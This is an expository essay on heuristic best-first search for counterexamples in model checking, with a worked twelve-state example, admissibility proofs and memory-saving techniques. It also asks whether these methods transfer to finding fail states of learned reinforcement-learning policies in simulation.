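# Heuristic best-first search for counterexamples in model checking, and whether it transfers to finding failures of learned policies in simulation

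## What is being searched, and for what?

Model checking automatically checks whether a model of a computer system can ever do something its designers have forbidden. Engineers have applied it since the 1980s to circuits, communication protocols and device drivers. The checker works through the states the system can reach, and if it finds a forbidden one, it outputs the steps that lead there. Most systems have far more states than any computer can visit, so the order of the visits matters. Heuristic best-first search computes a number for each state, usually an estimate of how many steps separate that state from a violation, and visits the most promising states first.

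Researchers developed heuristic best-first search to find counterexamples in protocols and programs. Testing a neural network that steers a car in a simulator is a similar problem, because a few of the huge number of possible drives may end in a crash, and someone has to find them before the car goes on the road. How far the method transfers depends on what the search would explore in the new setting and what it would look for.

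### A small protocol with a bug

Suppose two processes share a printer that only one of them may use at a time. *CS477 Formal Software Development Methods* (Gunter, 2018) gives a short, faulty protocol for this kind of problem, written in the modelling language of the model checker SPIN. Each process waits until the shared variable "flag" is 0, sets it to 1, adds one to a counter, and can then print. When finished, it subtracts one from the counter and sets the flag back to 0. The counter therefore holds the number of processes using the printer and must never reach 2.

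A state of this protocol consists of how far each process has got and the values of the two variables. A *transition system* is a set of states, some of them initial, with the steps that lead from one state to the next. This protocol has one initial state, with both processes at the beginning and both variables at 0. When both processes can move, either may take the next step, because nothing fixes their relative speed. If each of the five operations counts as one step and each process runs once, the protocol can reach 42 different states.

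The rule about the counter is a *safety property*, a requirement that a bad state is never reached. A *counterexample*, or error trail, is a path from an initial state to a state that violates the property. The shortest one here has six steps. Process A reads the flag as 0, and process B does the same before A sets it. Both then set the flag to 1, and then both add one to the counter, bringing it to 2. Only one of the 42 states is bad, and it is reachable because each process tests the flag and sets it in separate steps.

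Mistakes like this are easy to make and hard to notice. SPIN can also simulate a model by choosing steps at random. Gunter shows two such runs, and neither reveals a violation. A 1997 article about SPIN in Dr. Dobb's uses as its example an incorrect algorithm for the same problem, which H. Hyman published in 1966 as a simplification of a correct one.

Some requirements are liveness properties, which demand that something good eventually happens, for instance that every process gets to print. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), a concrete counterexample is enough to refute a safety property, whereas refuting a liveness property takes a formal argument. In the printer example, a six-step run is enough to refute the safety property, but no finite run shows by itself that a process will wait forever.

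### Why the states multiply

*Explicit-state model checking* generates and stores states one at a time. The checker keeps a list of states that it has found but not yet explored, and a record of every state it has seen so that it doesn't explore the same state twice. It takes a state from the list, generates all its successors (an *expansion*), tests each new one against the property, and adds it to the list. For the printer protocol, this search takes no noticeable time.

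The search gets harder as the system grows, because a global state combines one local state from every process. With *k* processes and *n* local states each, there are up to *n*^*k* combinations. In the printer protocol, each process has six positions in its program, so two processes have 36 combinations, ten have about 60 million, and twenty have more than 3 × 10¹⁵. The protocol allows all of these combinations, because any number of processes can pass the test while the flag is still 0 and then advance at their own pace. Variables also add to the number of states. The opening exercise in *Spin Verification Examples and Exercises* only increments a one-byte counter, which takes 256 values. A second independent one-byte counter would raise the number of combinations to 65,536.

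This exponential growth is the *state explosion* problem. *Progress on the State Explosion Problem in Model Checking* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2001) observed that it limits methods that enumerate states explicitly to relatively small examples. Researchers have responded by representing whole sets of states symbolically, grouping states together in a coarser model, or giving up on visiting every state.

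### Proving and hunting

Edelkamp, Lluch Lafuente and Leue (2001), in *Directed Explicit Model Checking with HSF-SPIN*, distinguish two uses of a model checker. One is complete validation, where the checker covers the whole state space to establish that the model is correct. This is hardly ever possible for realistic systems, because time or memory runs out. The other, which they thought more common, is debugging, where the engineer expects that errors remain and wants to find one quickly.

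Search order affects how quickly a checker finds an error, but not how many states it must visit to prove there is none. If the printer protocol were correct, the checker would have to visit every reachable state, whatever the order. Since the protocol is faulty, a lucky order generates the bad state on the sixth expansion, and an unlucky one only on the fortieth. That difference is negligible with 42 states, but with 10¹⁵ the order can determine whether the engineer sees the error at all.

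So guidance mainly helps find bugs. *Survey on Directed Model Checking* (Edelkamp, Schuppan and colleagues, 2009) calls *directed model checking*, the established name for the guided version, a "bug-hunting technique". Its two basic algorithms are greedy best-first search, which uses only the estimated distance still to go, and A\*, which also counts the steps already taken. Guidance is also meant to shorten the trails that lead to errors. *Directed explicit-state model checking in the validation of communication protocols* (Edelkamp, Leue and Lluch Lafuente, 2004) criticizes existing checkers because, although they found errors efficiently enough, they returned needlessly long trails that made the errors hard to understand. *06172 Executive Summary* (Edelkamp, Leue and Visser, 2007), which summarizes a 2006 seminar on the subject, lists short trails first among the benefits and claims more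 efficient exploration only "in some instances".

A search that finds no errors proves little unless it was complete. According to *Handling State Space Explosion*, CMC, a checker that runs on the actual code of network protocols, does not guarantee a complete search and tries to explore as many behaviours as it can before its resources run out. A counterexample is valid even if it was found by luck or guesswork, because anyone can replay it step by step and see the bad state at the end.

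### From a protocol to a policy

A *policy* is a function that chooses an agent's action from what the agent observes. The policies considered here are usually neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with numerical rewards. The *simulator* is the program that computes what happens next in the simulated world, given the current state and the agent's action. An *episode* is one run from a starting configuration to an end. A *fail state* is a state of the simulated world that counts as failure, such as a collision. Corso and colleagues give an example from aviation, in which two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Any state that breaks both limits is a fail state, and the requirement is a safety property like the one about the printer.

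In such a world, the agent chooses actions and the environment determines everything else: where the other aircraft starts, how its pilot reacts, what the wind does. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) models this as a set of states *S*, some of them initial, a set of actions *A*, and a function *T* that gives, for each state *s* and each action *a* available there, the set *T*(*s*, *a*) of states that may follow. A policy π picks a single action π(*s*) in each state. Once training is over and the policy is fixed, transitions for actions it does not pick are irrelevant. Deleting them leaves the *policy graph*, in which the successors of *s* are exactly the states in *T*(*s*, π(*s*)), so any remaining branching comes from the environment.

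The policy graph is a transition system, and a path through it from an initial state to a fail state is a counterexample. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, express the safety of a policy by a value that is either 0 or 1:

*V*^π(*s*) = 1 if *s* is a fail state; otherwise *V*^π(*s*) = the maximum of *V*^π(*s*′) over all *s*′ in *T*(*s*, π(*s*)).

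The value is 1 when some path from *s* ends in failure, and 0 otherwise. Taking the maximum amounts to letting an adversary pick every outcome. In the printer protocol, the adversary was the scheduler, which let B move at the worst moment. Here it is the weather, the traffic or the other pilot.

The neural network therefore adds no branching, however many weights it has, because it is a function that the search calls once per expansion to get the next action. This assumes that the network always returns the same action for the same observation and has no memory. If it chooses actions at random, that choice adds branching. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) separates feed-forward networks, which react only to the present input, from recurrent ones, which carry information forward from earlier inputs. A recurrent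 network can choose different actions in the same scene, so the search state must include the contents of its memory as well as a snapshot of the world.

In *COOL-MC* (2026), a network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons manages the maintenance of three bridges over a 20-year episode. The state records the condition of each bridge on a scale from 0 to 9, the year, and the money left in the current four-year budget. Each year the network picks one of four treatments for each bridge, from doing nothing to full replacement. A bridge fails when its condition reaches 0. Without a fixed policy, the model has 156,579 states and 50,915,203 transitions, or about 325 transitions per state. With the policy fixed, the part relevant to failure has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, or about eight per state. Three untouched bridges can also change in eight ways, since each can keep its condition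 or drop by one grade, so the remaining transitions roughly represent the bridges' decay. They still include counterexamples, since a bridge fails with a probability of 3.55% under this policy.

The saving varies widely. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied the same software to a model of intensive care built from about 17,000 patient records. Fixing the treatment policy cut the transitions from 112,821 to 35,045, but all 717 states stayed reachable because patients respond to treatment in so many different ways. In both cases, the program builds the reachable part of the model by ordinary explicit-state exploration. Starting from the initial state, it queries the policy for an action, adds every successor with positive probability, and repeats this for each new state. It then attaches the transition probabilities, which a policy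 graph does not need.

In the most extreme case, the environment has no choices either. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) studies small grid worlds where every action has one certain outcome. Each state then has one successor, so the starting position fixes the whole episode, and a computer can list the complete graph. All of these examples are small models with discrete states. A realistic driving simulator doesn't provide a list of possible successors, and how much that changes is a separate question.

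In principle, model checking can still be used both to prove safety and to hunt for failures when the system is a learned policy. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) aim for proof. They build a coarser graph that contains every behaviour of the policy graph and possibly some extra ones, so if the coarse graph is safe, the policy is too. Their method derives useful bounds on the probability of failure for their benchmarks, but when they encoded the same problems directly for leading probabilistic model checkers, the checkers could "barely solve anything". For large systems, Corso and colleagues think the only feasible option is often to hunt for failures by black-box testing, which uses only the system's inputs and outputs.

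### Four questions in one

A protocol's transition system and a policy graph are the same kind of object. The question of transfer is whether a search that finds short paths to bad states in the transition system also finds paths to fail states in the policy graph, and whether those paths are as meaningful. This question divides into four, which may have different answers.

Best-first search leaves a path when it stops looking promising and resumes another that it left earlier. Switching takes almost no computation in a protocol model, because a state is a short record in memory. A simulator has to be able to save the state of an episode and restore it later, and the search needs some way to tell whether two states are the same.

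The estimates that guide the search can fail even where the algorithm runs well. In the printer protocol, one can read from the program how many steps each process still needs before it adds one to the counter, and the sum is a sensible estimate of the distance to a violation. A trained network has no program text of that kind. Jain and colleagues use a simple measure of how far the state's variables are from satisfying the unsafe condition, which does not take the network into account.

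Only experiments against a stated baseline can establish how much faster best-first search is. For protocols, the natural baselines are depth-first and breadth-first search, with effort measured by the number of states expanded. For policies, the obvious baseline is running many random episodes, with effort measured by simulator time. A large gain over the protocol baselines does not imply any gain over random episodes.

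Finally, the results of the two searches differ in what they mean. The six steps to the bad state in the printer protocol show a defect that the protocol's designer can repair. A path to a collision in a simulator may show a defect in the policy, but it may also show a situation no policy could have escaped, a chain of events too improbable to matter much, or an error in the simulator.

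## How does best-first search find a counterexample?

Best-first, breadth-first and depth-first search differ only in how they choose the next state to expand, so the same loop describes all three.

### One loop for every search

The *open list* holds the states waiting to be expanded, and the *closed list* holds those already expanded. For each state *s*, the search stores *g*(*s*), the number of steps on the shortest path to *s* found so far, and a pointer to the state before *s* on that path. A guided search also computes *h*(*s*), an estimate of the number of steps from *s* to a violation, usually based on the property being checked and the structure of the system. The search then works as follows.

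1. Put the initial states on the open list with *g* = 0.
2. If the open list is empty, stop. No reachable state violates the property.
3. Take the state with the best score from the open list and move it to the closed list. If it is a bad state, stop and report the path to it.
4. Otherwise expand it. Each successor gets a *g* one higher than that of the state just expanded.
5. Look up each successor in both lists. If it is new, add it to the open list. If it is already there with an equal or lower *g*, discard it. If the new *g* is lower, update the stored *g* and the pointer. Return to step 2.

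Step 5, *duplicate detection*, prevents the search from going round a cycle forever or exploring the same region again for every path that leads into it. The program usually stores the states in a hash table, which computes each state's position in memory from its contents, so a lookup takes about the same time as the number of states grows. To recover the counterexample, the program follows the pointers back from the bad state to an initial one and reverses the resulting path.

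The score in step 3 determines the kind of search. Breadth-first search takes the state with the lowest *g*, and depth-first search takes the one it found most recently. *Greedy best-first search* takes the lowest *h*, *A\** the lowest *g* + *h*, and *weighted A\** the lowest *g* + *w*·*h*, where *w* is a constant greater than 1.

### A graph worked by hand

Suppose a system has twelve states, with S as the initial state and X as the only bad one. The last column gives the true distance to X, which is not available to the search.

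| State | Successors | *h* | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | A, B, C | 3 | 4 |
| A | D, E | 4 | 7 |
| B | F | 2 | 4 |
| C | G | 3 | 3 |
| D | I | 5 | 9 |
| E | J | 4 | 6 |
| F | G | 2 | 3 |
| G | H | 2 | 2 |
| H | X | 1 | 1 |
| I | A | 5 | 8 |
| J | S | 4 | 5 |
| X | none | 0 | 0 |

There are two sensible routes to X. The one through C has four steps (S, C, G, H, X), and the one through B has five (S, B, F, G, H, X). The estimates are misleading at the first step, because B looks closer to X than C does but is further away. The region behind A only leads back to states the search has already visited.

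Breadth-first search, taking successors in alphabetical order, expands S, then A, B and C, then D, E, F and G, and then I, J and H. Expanding H produces X. By then the search has expanded all 11 other states, and its path to X has four steps.

Greedy search expands S and finds A, B and C, with estimates of 4, 2 and 3. It expands B, then F, G and H, because each has a lower estimate than C. It reaches X after five expansions, but by the five-step path. It never expands C, so it misses the two-step path from S to G.

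A\* also begins with B, but then switches to another branch. If two states have the same score, it takes the one with the lower *h*.

| Expansion | State | Open list afterwards, with *g* + *h* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | B 1+2=3, C 1+3=4, A 1+4=5 |
| 2 | B | F 2+2=4, C 1+3=4, A 1+4=5 |
| 3 | F | C 1+3=4, G 3+2=5, A 1+4=5 |
| 4 | C | G 2+2=4, A 1+4=5 |
| 5 | G | H 3+1=4, A 1+4=5 |
| 6 | H | X 4+0=4, A 1+4=5 |

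At the third expansion, A\* finds G by the longer route, with a total of 5. C is now the best candidate, and expanding it produces G again, this time with *g* = 2. The search updates G and its pointer, and eventually reports a path with four steps.

Given enough memory, all five searches find a violation in a finite graph if one is reachable, but they offer different guarantees about the length of the counterexample.

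| Search | Expansions here | Path length here | Guarantee on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | 11 | 4 | shortest |
| Depth-first | 10 | 5 | none |
| Greedy best-first | 5 | 5 | none |
| A\* | 6 | 4 | shortest, if *h* never overestimates |
| Weighted A\*, *w* = 3 | 5 | 5 | at most *w* times the shortest, if *h* never overestimates |

The depth-first figure is largely luck. In alphabetical order, the search exhausts the useless region behind A before it tries B. In reverse alphabetical order, it would go straight through C and find the four-step path after four expansions, fewer than any guided search in the table.

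### When the path is certain to be the shortest

*A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) introduced A\* with the example of a road map. No road between two cities can be shorter than the straight line between them, so the straight-line distance never overestimates the distance left to travel. A heuristic with this property is *admissible*. The *h* in the table is admissible because no entry exceeds the true distance.

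Admissibility is enough to make A\* return a shortest path. Suppose the shortest path to a violation has *L* steps. Until the search ends, the open list contains some state on that path whose *g* is exact. Its *h* doesn't overestimate, so its *g* + *h* is at most *L*. A bad state has *h* = 0, so its score is the length of the path that led to it. If that length is more than *L*, the state on the shortest path has a lower score and the search takes it first.

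The argument requires the search to test each state when removing it from the open list, as in step 3. If the search stopped as soon as it generated a bad state, it might stop on a path that is too long. When every step has length 1, this can happen only if *h* is 0 for some state that isn't bad, but it happens easily when steps have different lengths. Breadth-first search can safely stop when it generates a bad state, as Edelkamp and colleagues note in their survey.

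Guaranteeing a shortest path requires some extra expansions. In the example, B has a score of 3, so after the first expansion a three-step violation through B is still possible, and any algorithm with this guarantee has to expand B to rule it out. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved more generally that, apart from ties, no algorithm with the same guarantee and the same information expands fewer states than A\*. Their proof assumes that the heuristic is *consistent*, meaning that it never falls by more than the cost of a step. When every step has cost one, this means *h*(*s*) ≤ 1 + *h*(*s*′) for every successor *s*′ of *s*. A consistent heuristic that is 0 at bad states is always admissible, but an admissible heuristic may not be consistent.

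Consistency also determines whether A\* may have to expand a state twice. Suppose *h*(G) were 0 instead of 2. The heuristic would still be admissible but not consistent, because it would drop from 3 at C to 0 at G in a single step. A\* would reach G through B and F with a score of 3 + 0 and expand it before C. On expanding C, it would find a two-step path to G, which would already be on the closed list with *g* = 3. It would have to *reopen* G, which means putting it back on the open list, and expand it again. The search would make seven expansions and still return the four-step path. If it ignored the better route to G, it would return the five-step one.

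With a consistent heuristic, A\* never reopens a state, because it has already found a shortest path to every state it expands. With an inconsistent heuristic, reopening can in theory increase the number of expansions exponentially, although Edelkamp and colleagues write that it works well in practice.

### Accepting a longer path

A reasonably short trail found soon may be enough for an engineer hunting for a bug, even if it isn't the shortest. Weighted A\* multiplies the estimate by *w*, which makes the search less likely to go back to states near the start. With *w* = 1 it is A\*, and as *w* grows it behaves more like greedy search.

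The proof of its bound follows the one for A\*. Take again the state on a shortest path that is waiting with an exact *g*, and let *d* be its true distance to the violation, so that *g* + *d* = *L*. With an admissible *h*, its score satisfies

*g* + *w*·*h* ≤ *g* + *w*·*d* ≤ *w*·(*g* + *d*) = *w*·*L*.

The search always takes the state with the lowest score first, so the path it finds to a bad state has at most *w*·*L* steps. In the example, the bound for *w* = 3 is 12 steps, and the search returns a path of five steps.

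Such a gap is normal. In *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A\*'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)*, Holte, Majadas and colleagues (2019) ran weighted A\* on 568 planning problems with six heuristics and values of *w* from 1.2 to 16. For five of the heuristics, the median solution was optimal at every *w*. For the sixth, the median rose to 1.1 times the optimum at *w* = 16. Part of the reason for the gap is that the second inequality above multiplies *g* by *w*, although the search never does. These results probably make the method look slightly better than it is, because the set includes only problems that every combination of heuristic and *w* solved within 30 minutes and 8 GB. On three other kinds of problem, including the sliding-tile puzzle, the median solution was longer than optimal at *w* = 2 and above.

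If *h* is consistent, dividing the length of the path found by the lowest *g* + *h* on the open list when the search ends gives a better bound. In the example with *w* = 3, state C is still on the open list with *g* + *h* = 1 + 3 = 4, so the five-step path is at most 5/4 times as long as the shortest. The bound is exact here because the shortest path has four steps.

Multiplying a consistent *h* by *w* can make it inconsistent, so weighted A\* may also find shorter paths to closed states. It can ignore these paths and keep its bound. *Conditions for Avoiding Node Re-expansions in Bounded Suboptimal Search* (2019) reports that other bounded-suboptimal algorithms have to re-expand states. This simplicity may be one reason weighted A\* has lasted. Shperberg, Morad and colleagues still used it as the standard baseline for new algorithms in *Bidirectional Bounded-Suboptimal Heuristic Search with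 Consistent Heuristics* (2025).

HSF-SPIN, a guided version of the model checker SPIN, makes the same adjustment, written differently. Edelkamp and colleagues score a state by α*g* + (1 − α)*h*, with α between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 gives breadth-first search, 0 gives greedy search, and 1/4 gives the same order as *w* = 3. When α is below 1/2, the search no longer guarantees a shortest path.

In this literature, "weight" can also mean a number attached to a particular state or transition. In a weighted graph, each transition has its own cost, and *g* adds up these costs instead of counting steps. Approver, a protocol checker that Jan Hajek wrote in the late 1970s, used the property under test to compute a priority for each waiting state. These numbers vary between states or transitions, while *w* is constant for the whole search, so calling them costs or priorities avoids confusion.

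### Running out of memory

Both lists grow as the search goes on, and the closed list usually takes up most of the memory. Korf (1985) pointed out in *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening* that a computer that generates a million states per minute and has room for a million states fills its memory in one minute. Greedy search delays this if its estimates are good, but A\* often has to keep many states to be sure that no shorter path exists.

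Korf's answer was *iterative deepening A\**, or IDA\*. It runs a series of depth-first searches, each of which turns back wherever *g* + *h* exceeds a threshold. The first threshold is the estimate for the initial state, and each later one is the lowest value that exceeded the previous threshold. In the example, the first search has a threshold of 3, expands S and B, and turns back at A, C and F. The lowest value it rejected is 4, so the second search uses that as its threshold and expands S, B, F, C, G and H before reaching X. The two searches make eight expansions in total, two more than A\*, and find the same four-step path. Apart from some bookkeeping, IDA\* only has to store the path it is currently exploring.

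Repeating the search adds little work when the graph branches a lot, because most states lie at the deepest level. For the unguided version, Korf showed that repetition multiplies the work by at most (1 − 1/*b*)⁻² if every state has *b* successors, which is 4 for *b* = 2 and about 1.2 for *b* = 10. He also tested IDA\* on 100 random positions of the Fifteen Puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame. IDA\* solved all of them, with a median time of 30 minutes, while A\* solved none because it ran out of memory after storing about 30,000 states.

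Protocols are harder for IDA\* than the puzzle is. IDA\* doesn't store states after leaving them, so it explores a state again for every path that reaches it within the threshold. The two five-step processes of the printer protocol have only 36 combined positions, but if neither affected the other, they could take their steps in 252 different orders to reach the last position. In a system of many processes, the time spent exploring states again can easily outweigh the memory saved.

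*Bit-state hashing* makes the record of visited states much smaller. The program reserves a large array of bits, all 0 at first, and computes a position in the array from each state it reaches. If the bit there is 0, the state is certainly new, and the program sets the bit to 1. If the bit is already 1, the program treats the state as visited and discards it. This is a mistake if the bit was set by a different state with the same position. To make such collisions rarer, the program can compute several positions for each state and discard it only if all their bits are 1. Dillinger and Manolios (2004), in *Bloom Filters in Probabilistic Verification*, identify this array as a Bloom filter, a data structure for storing sets approximately.

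In *An analysis of bitstate hashing*, Holzmann (1996) measured how many states the method misses on a protocol with 427,567 reachable states. An exhaustive search took 71.83 MB. With two bits per state and a 4.19 MB array, the search reached 427,459 states and missed 108. By his formula, the average chance of a collision is at most about (4/3)(*N*/*M*)² for *N* states and *M* bits, which gives at most about 93 collisions here, close to the number of states missed. The two numbers need not agree exactly, because a collision can cause the search to miss several successors, or none if it reaches them by other routes.

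The search still reached 86% of the states with only 0.26 MB, about five bits per state. The main alternative, hash compaction, stores a 64-bit summary of each state instead of setting bits. It missed no states at 4.19 MB, but at 0.26 MB it had room for less than 8% of them. *Enhanced Probabilistic Verification with 3Spin and 3Murphi* therefore recommends bit-state hashing with a few bits per state when the size of the state space is unknown, as it usually is on a first attempt.

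A search that uses bit-state hashing cannot prove that a system is safe, since even 99.9% coverage is incomplete. Any violation it finds is still valid, because it keeps the actual states along its current path.

The search also loses its guarantee of a shortest path, even without a collision, because a bit records that the search has seen a state but not at what *g*. Suppose IDA\* in the example marks every state it generates, with a fresh array for each threshold. At threshold 4, it first reaches G through F with a score of 5, marks it and turns back. When it later reaches G through C with a score of 4, it finds G marked and ignores it. It then raises the threshold to 5 and returns the five-step path. HSF-SPIN combines IDA\* with bit-state hashing despite such cases, and Edelkamp and colleagues report that its trails are often still the shortest.

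### Violations that never end

Liveness properties need a different kind of search because only an infinite run can violate them. In a finite graph, an infinite run must return to some state, so the search has to find a reachable cycle on which the required event never happens. Model checkers usually do this with a *nested depth-first search*, in which one search looks for states that could lie on such a cycle and a second looks for a way from each of them back to the path that led there. The heuristic can guide the second search fairly well because its target states are known, but the first has no such target. Edelkamp and colleagues describe a method in their survey that avoids this problem. The checker guesses a state, records a copy of it, and treats a return to that state as the bad event if the run in between violates the property. This turns the liveness property into a safety property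 that A\* can handle, but adding a copy of another state to each state roughly squares the size of the state space.

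## Where do the estimates that steer the search come from?

The worked example above gave an estimate for each of its twelve states, but a real model checker has to compute one for every state it generates, quickly and without knowing whether a violation exists. It can derive the estimate from the property under test, a simplified copy of the model, or the structure of the program.

### Measuring the distance to a formula

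The property already describes the bad states, so a checker can estimate how far a state is from fitting the description. HSF-SPIN splits the description into parts and estimates how many steps each part needs. Edelkamp, Mehler and Jabbar (2005), in *Tutorial on Directed Model Checking*, give these rules:

| Part of the formula | Estimated steps until it holds |
|---|---|
| Boolean variable *v* | 0 if *v* is true, 1 if it is false |
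| Process *i* is at position *p* | fewest steps from its present position to *p* in its own program |
| Comparison of two numbers | 0 if it holds, otherwise the difference between them |
| Queue is full | capacity minus current length |
| Queue is empty | current length |
| *f* or *g* | the smaller of the two estimates |
| *f* and *g* | the sum of the two estimates |

The rules for negated formulas mirror those for the formulas themselves. The estimate for "not *v*" is 1 if *v* is true. The estimate for "not both *f* and *g*" is the smaller of the estimates for "not *f*" and "not *g*", because only one of *f* and *g* has to be false. The checker computes the distances between positions once, before the search, in time that grows with the cube of the number of positions in a process. These distances leave out the *guards*, the conditions under which a process may take a step.

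In the printer protocol, the bad states are those where the counter equals 2. The counter starts at 0, so the initial estimate is 2, although the nearest violation is six steps away. The estimate stays at 2 for the first four steps of the shortest counterexample, because neither process changes the counter until the fifth. A region where the estimate is constant is called a *plateau*, and the heuristic can't guide the search there. An engineer could also describe the bad states as "A is printing and B is printing". Each process starts three steps from printing, so the initial estimate becomes their sum, 6, which is the true distance.

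The wording of a property can matter as much as the system's rules. In *Adapting an AI Planning Heuristic for Directed Model Checking* (2006), Kupferschmid, Hoffmann and colleagues tested three versions of Fischer's protocol, which keeps processes from using a resource at the same time. One version expressed the error through a variable that counts the offending processes. Heuristics built only from distances between positions could not handle this version because its error condition named no positions.

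Adding the estimates for each part of the target can overestimate the number of steps needed, because one step may satisfy several parts. The tutorial's main example is the dining philosophers, who sit round a table with one fork between neighbours. Each picks up the left fork, then the right, eats, and puts both back in a single step. Suppose there are two philosophers, the first is eating, and the target is "both forks are on the table and the first philosopher is thinking". The rules give 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, but one step is enough. The rule for numbers can also overestimate, because it assumes that a step changes a variable by at most one. Taking the largest estimate instead of the sum avoids the double counting but discards information. In the printer protocol, it would lower the initial estimate from 6 to 3.

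A checker that has already found a violation can aim for that state and try to reach it by a shorter path. One estimate is the *Hamming distance*, the number of bits in which two states differ. It is crude, since raising an eight-bit counter from 127 to 128 flips all eight bits in one step. Edelkamp and colleagues also measure how far each process is from its position in the known bad state and add up these distances. This sum is consistent in their model because each step moves only one process. In an example with four philosophers, nested depth-first search returns a path of four steps into a cycle of four. A\* with this estimate shortens the path and the cycle to two steps each.

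### Counting the processes that can still move

A deadlock is a state in which no process can take a step. The simplest estimate of the number of steps to a deadlock is the number of processes that can still move, which is 0 exactly when the system is deadlocked. This estimate takes little time to compute, but with ten processes it has only eleven possible values, so large plateaus of states with the same estimate are likely. It can also be too high, because a process that takes a shared resource may block several others at once.

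The checker can instead turn "deadlock" into a formula and apply the rules above. It lists the positions in which each process can get stuck. A philosopher can get stuck while thinking if the left fork is taken, or while holding the left fork if the right one is taken. A philosopher who is eating can always put the forks down. The deadlock formula requires every philosopher to be stuck in one of these two ways.

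When two philosophers are thinking and both forks are on the table, each philosopher is one step from being stuck, because only the left fork has to be gone. These distances add up to 2, which is the true distance to deadlock, since neither philosopher can continue after each takes the left fork. The number of processes that can still move is also 2.

When the first philosopher is eating and the second is thinking, the formula and the count of active processes both give 1, although the true distance is 3. The formula adds 0 for the second philosopher, who is already stuck, and 1 for the first, because the left fork is already taken and the first philosopher could return to thinking in one step. But that step puts both forks back and frees the second philosopher. Neither estimate accounts for a step that undoes a condition already met.

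### Distances in a simplified model

If a simplified model still permits every step of the original, its shortest path to a violation cannot be longer than the original's. The length of the simplified model's path is therefore an admissible estimate of the distance to a violation in the original. Edelkamp and colleagues describe in their survey how to generate guidance automatically from such abstractions.

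One way is to store the distances in a table. Before the main search, the checker searches backwards from the bad states of the simplified model and records every other state's distance from them. During the main search, it removes the same details from each new state and looks up the simplified state's distance. The distances between positions in the printer protocol already work like this. Without the flag, either process could advance at any time, and the sum of their distances to printing would be the exact distance to a violation. Keeping the flag would make the estimate more accurate, but every detail kept enlarges the table.

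Kupferschmid and colleagues instead solve a simplified problem again in every state of the search. The simplification has to be drastic, or the repeated work would take more time than it saves. They took it from automated planning, where a program looks for actions that lead to a goal. *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (Hoffmann, Edelkamp and colleagues, 2006) describes STRIPS, the simplest common planning language, in which an action makes some facts true and others false. Conditions and goals only require facts to be true, so ignoring the effects that make facts false makes any problem easier. Many planners estimate distances this way.

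The variables in a protocol can take many values, so Kupferschmid and colleagues generalized the idea by letting a variable keep every value it has had. In their example, a variable *v* starts at 0, the only step requires *v* = 0 and adds 1, and the target is *v* = 2. In reality *v* gets stuck at 1, so the target is unreachable. In the simplified version, the first step expands the set of values from {0} to {0, 1}. Since 0 is still in the set, the step can happen again, adding 1 to both values. The set becomes {0, 1, 2}, which includes the target after two steps.

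Calculating the fewest steps needed in the simplified problem is still NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. Kupferschmid and colleagues therefore use two approximations:

- The lower estimate, *h*^L, applies all possible steps simultaneously, round after round, and counts the rounds until the target appears. It is admissible.
- The upper estimate, *h*^U, works backwards from the target, selects steps that together achieve it, and counts them. It can exceed the true distance.

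Both estimates are infinite if the target never appears. In that case the real system cannot reach the target either, so the search can safely discard the state.

For the printer protocol, the simplified problem is small enough to solve exactly by hand. Its target is "A is printing and B is printing".

| State | Formula "counter is 2" | Formula "both are printing" | Simplified problem | True distance |
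|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither process has started | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both have read the flag as 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A has set the flag, B has not read it | 2 | 4 | 6 | infinite |
| A is printing, B has not read the flag | 1 | 3 | 5 | infinite |

In the last two states, B must wait until A has finished, and since each process runs only once, a violation is no longer possible. The formula "both are printing" gives the second and third states the same value, so greedy search may choose the wrong one. If it does, it expands the last two states unnecessarily and generates the violation on the eighth expansion instead of the sixth. In the simplified problem, B can proceed only after A has taken the extra steps that reset the flag, so the last two states get higher values and greedy search goes straight to the violation. Their values are still finite because A counts as printing in the simplified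 problem even after it has stopped.

The method works poorly when the same thing has to happen several times. In one of Kupferschmid and colleagues' examples, one process must go round a loop each time another advances. If the second process has *n* positions, the real path takes 2(*n* − 1) steps, but the simplified problem takes only *n*, because going round the loop once counts for every later advance. Their checker, UPPAAL, also handles systems with clocks, but the heuristic ignores the clocks because a clock that kept all its past values would soon have every value from zero upwards and provide no guidance.

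Using an admissible estimate also makes the search visit more states here. In the version of Fischer's protocol that names two of 15 processes, greedy search visited about 1.5 million states with the lower estimate, *h*^L, and 599 with the upper estimate, *h*^U. The lower estimate falls only when both named processes get closer to the error, whereas the upper one falls when either does.

### Rewarding unusual behaviour

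All these methods need a particular error to aim for. Groce and Visser, in *Heuristics for Model Checking Java Programs*, object that a large program may contain many assertions, possible deadlocks and uncaught exceptions. If every thread (a part of the program that runs alongside the others) contains an assertion, measuring the distance to all of them makes the search favour progress on every thread at once. They propose *structural heuristics*, which favour unexplored parts of the program's structure regardless of the error. Their checker, Java PathFinder, executes compiled Java programs and can observe every branch and thread switch.

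The first of these heuristics counts how often the search has taken each branch:

1. A state reached by a branch that the search has never taken gets the best value.
2. A state reached without taking a branch gets the next best.
3. A state reached by a branch taken before gets a worse value the more often the search has taken it.

Branch counting postpones repeated trips round a loop until the search has explored what comes after the loop. A more obvious measure, the percentage of branches covered, can keep the search on a path that has covered many branches but will cover no new ones. Groce and Visser compared the two on DEOS, an aircraft operating system with a known scheduling error. Search using the percentage measure ran out of memory in every reported run, while best-first search with branch counting found the error after 2,701 states. Search using random values also found it, after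 8,057 states in the best of several runs, so branch structure was useful but not essential.

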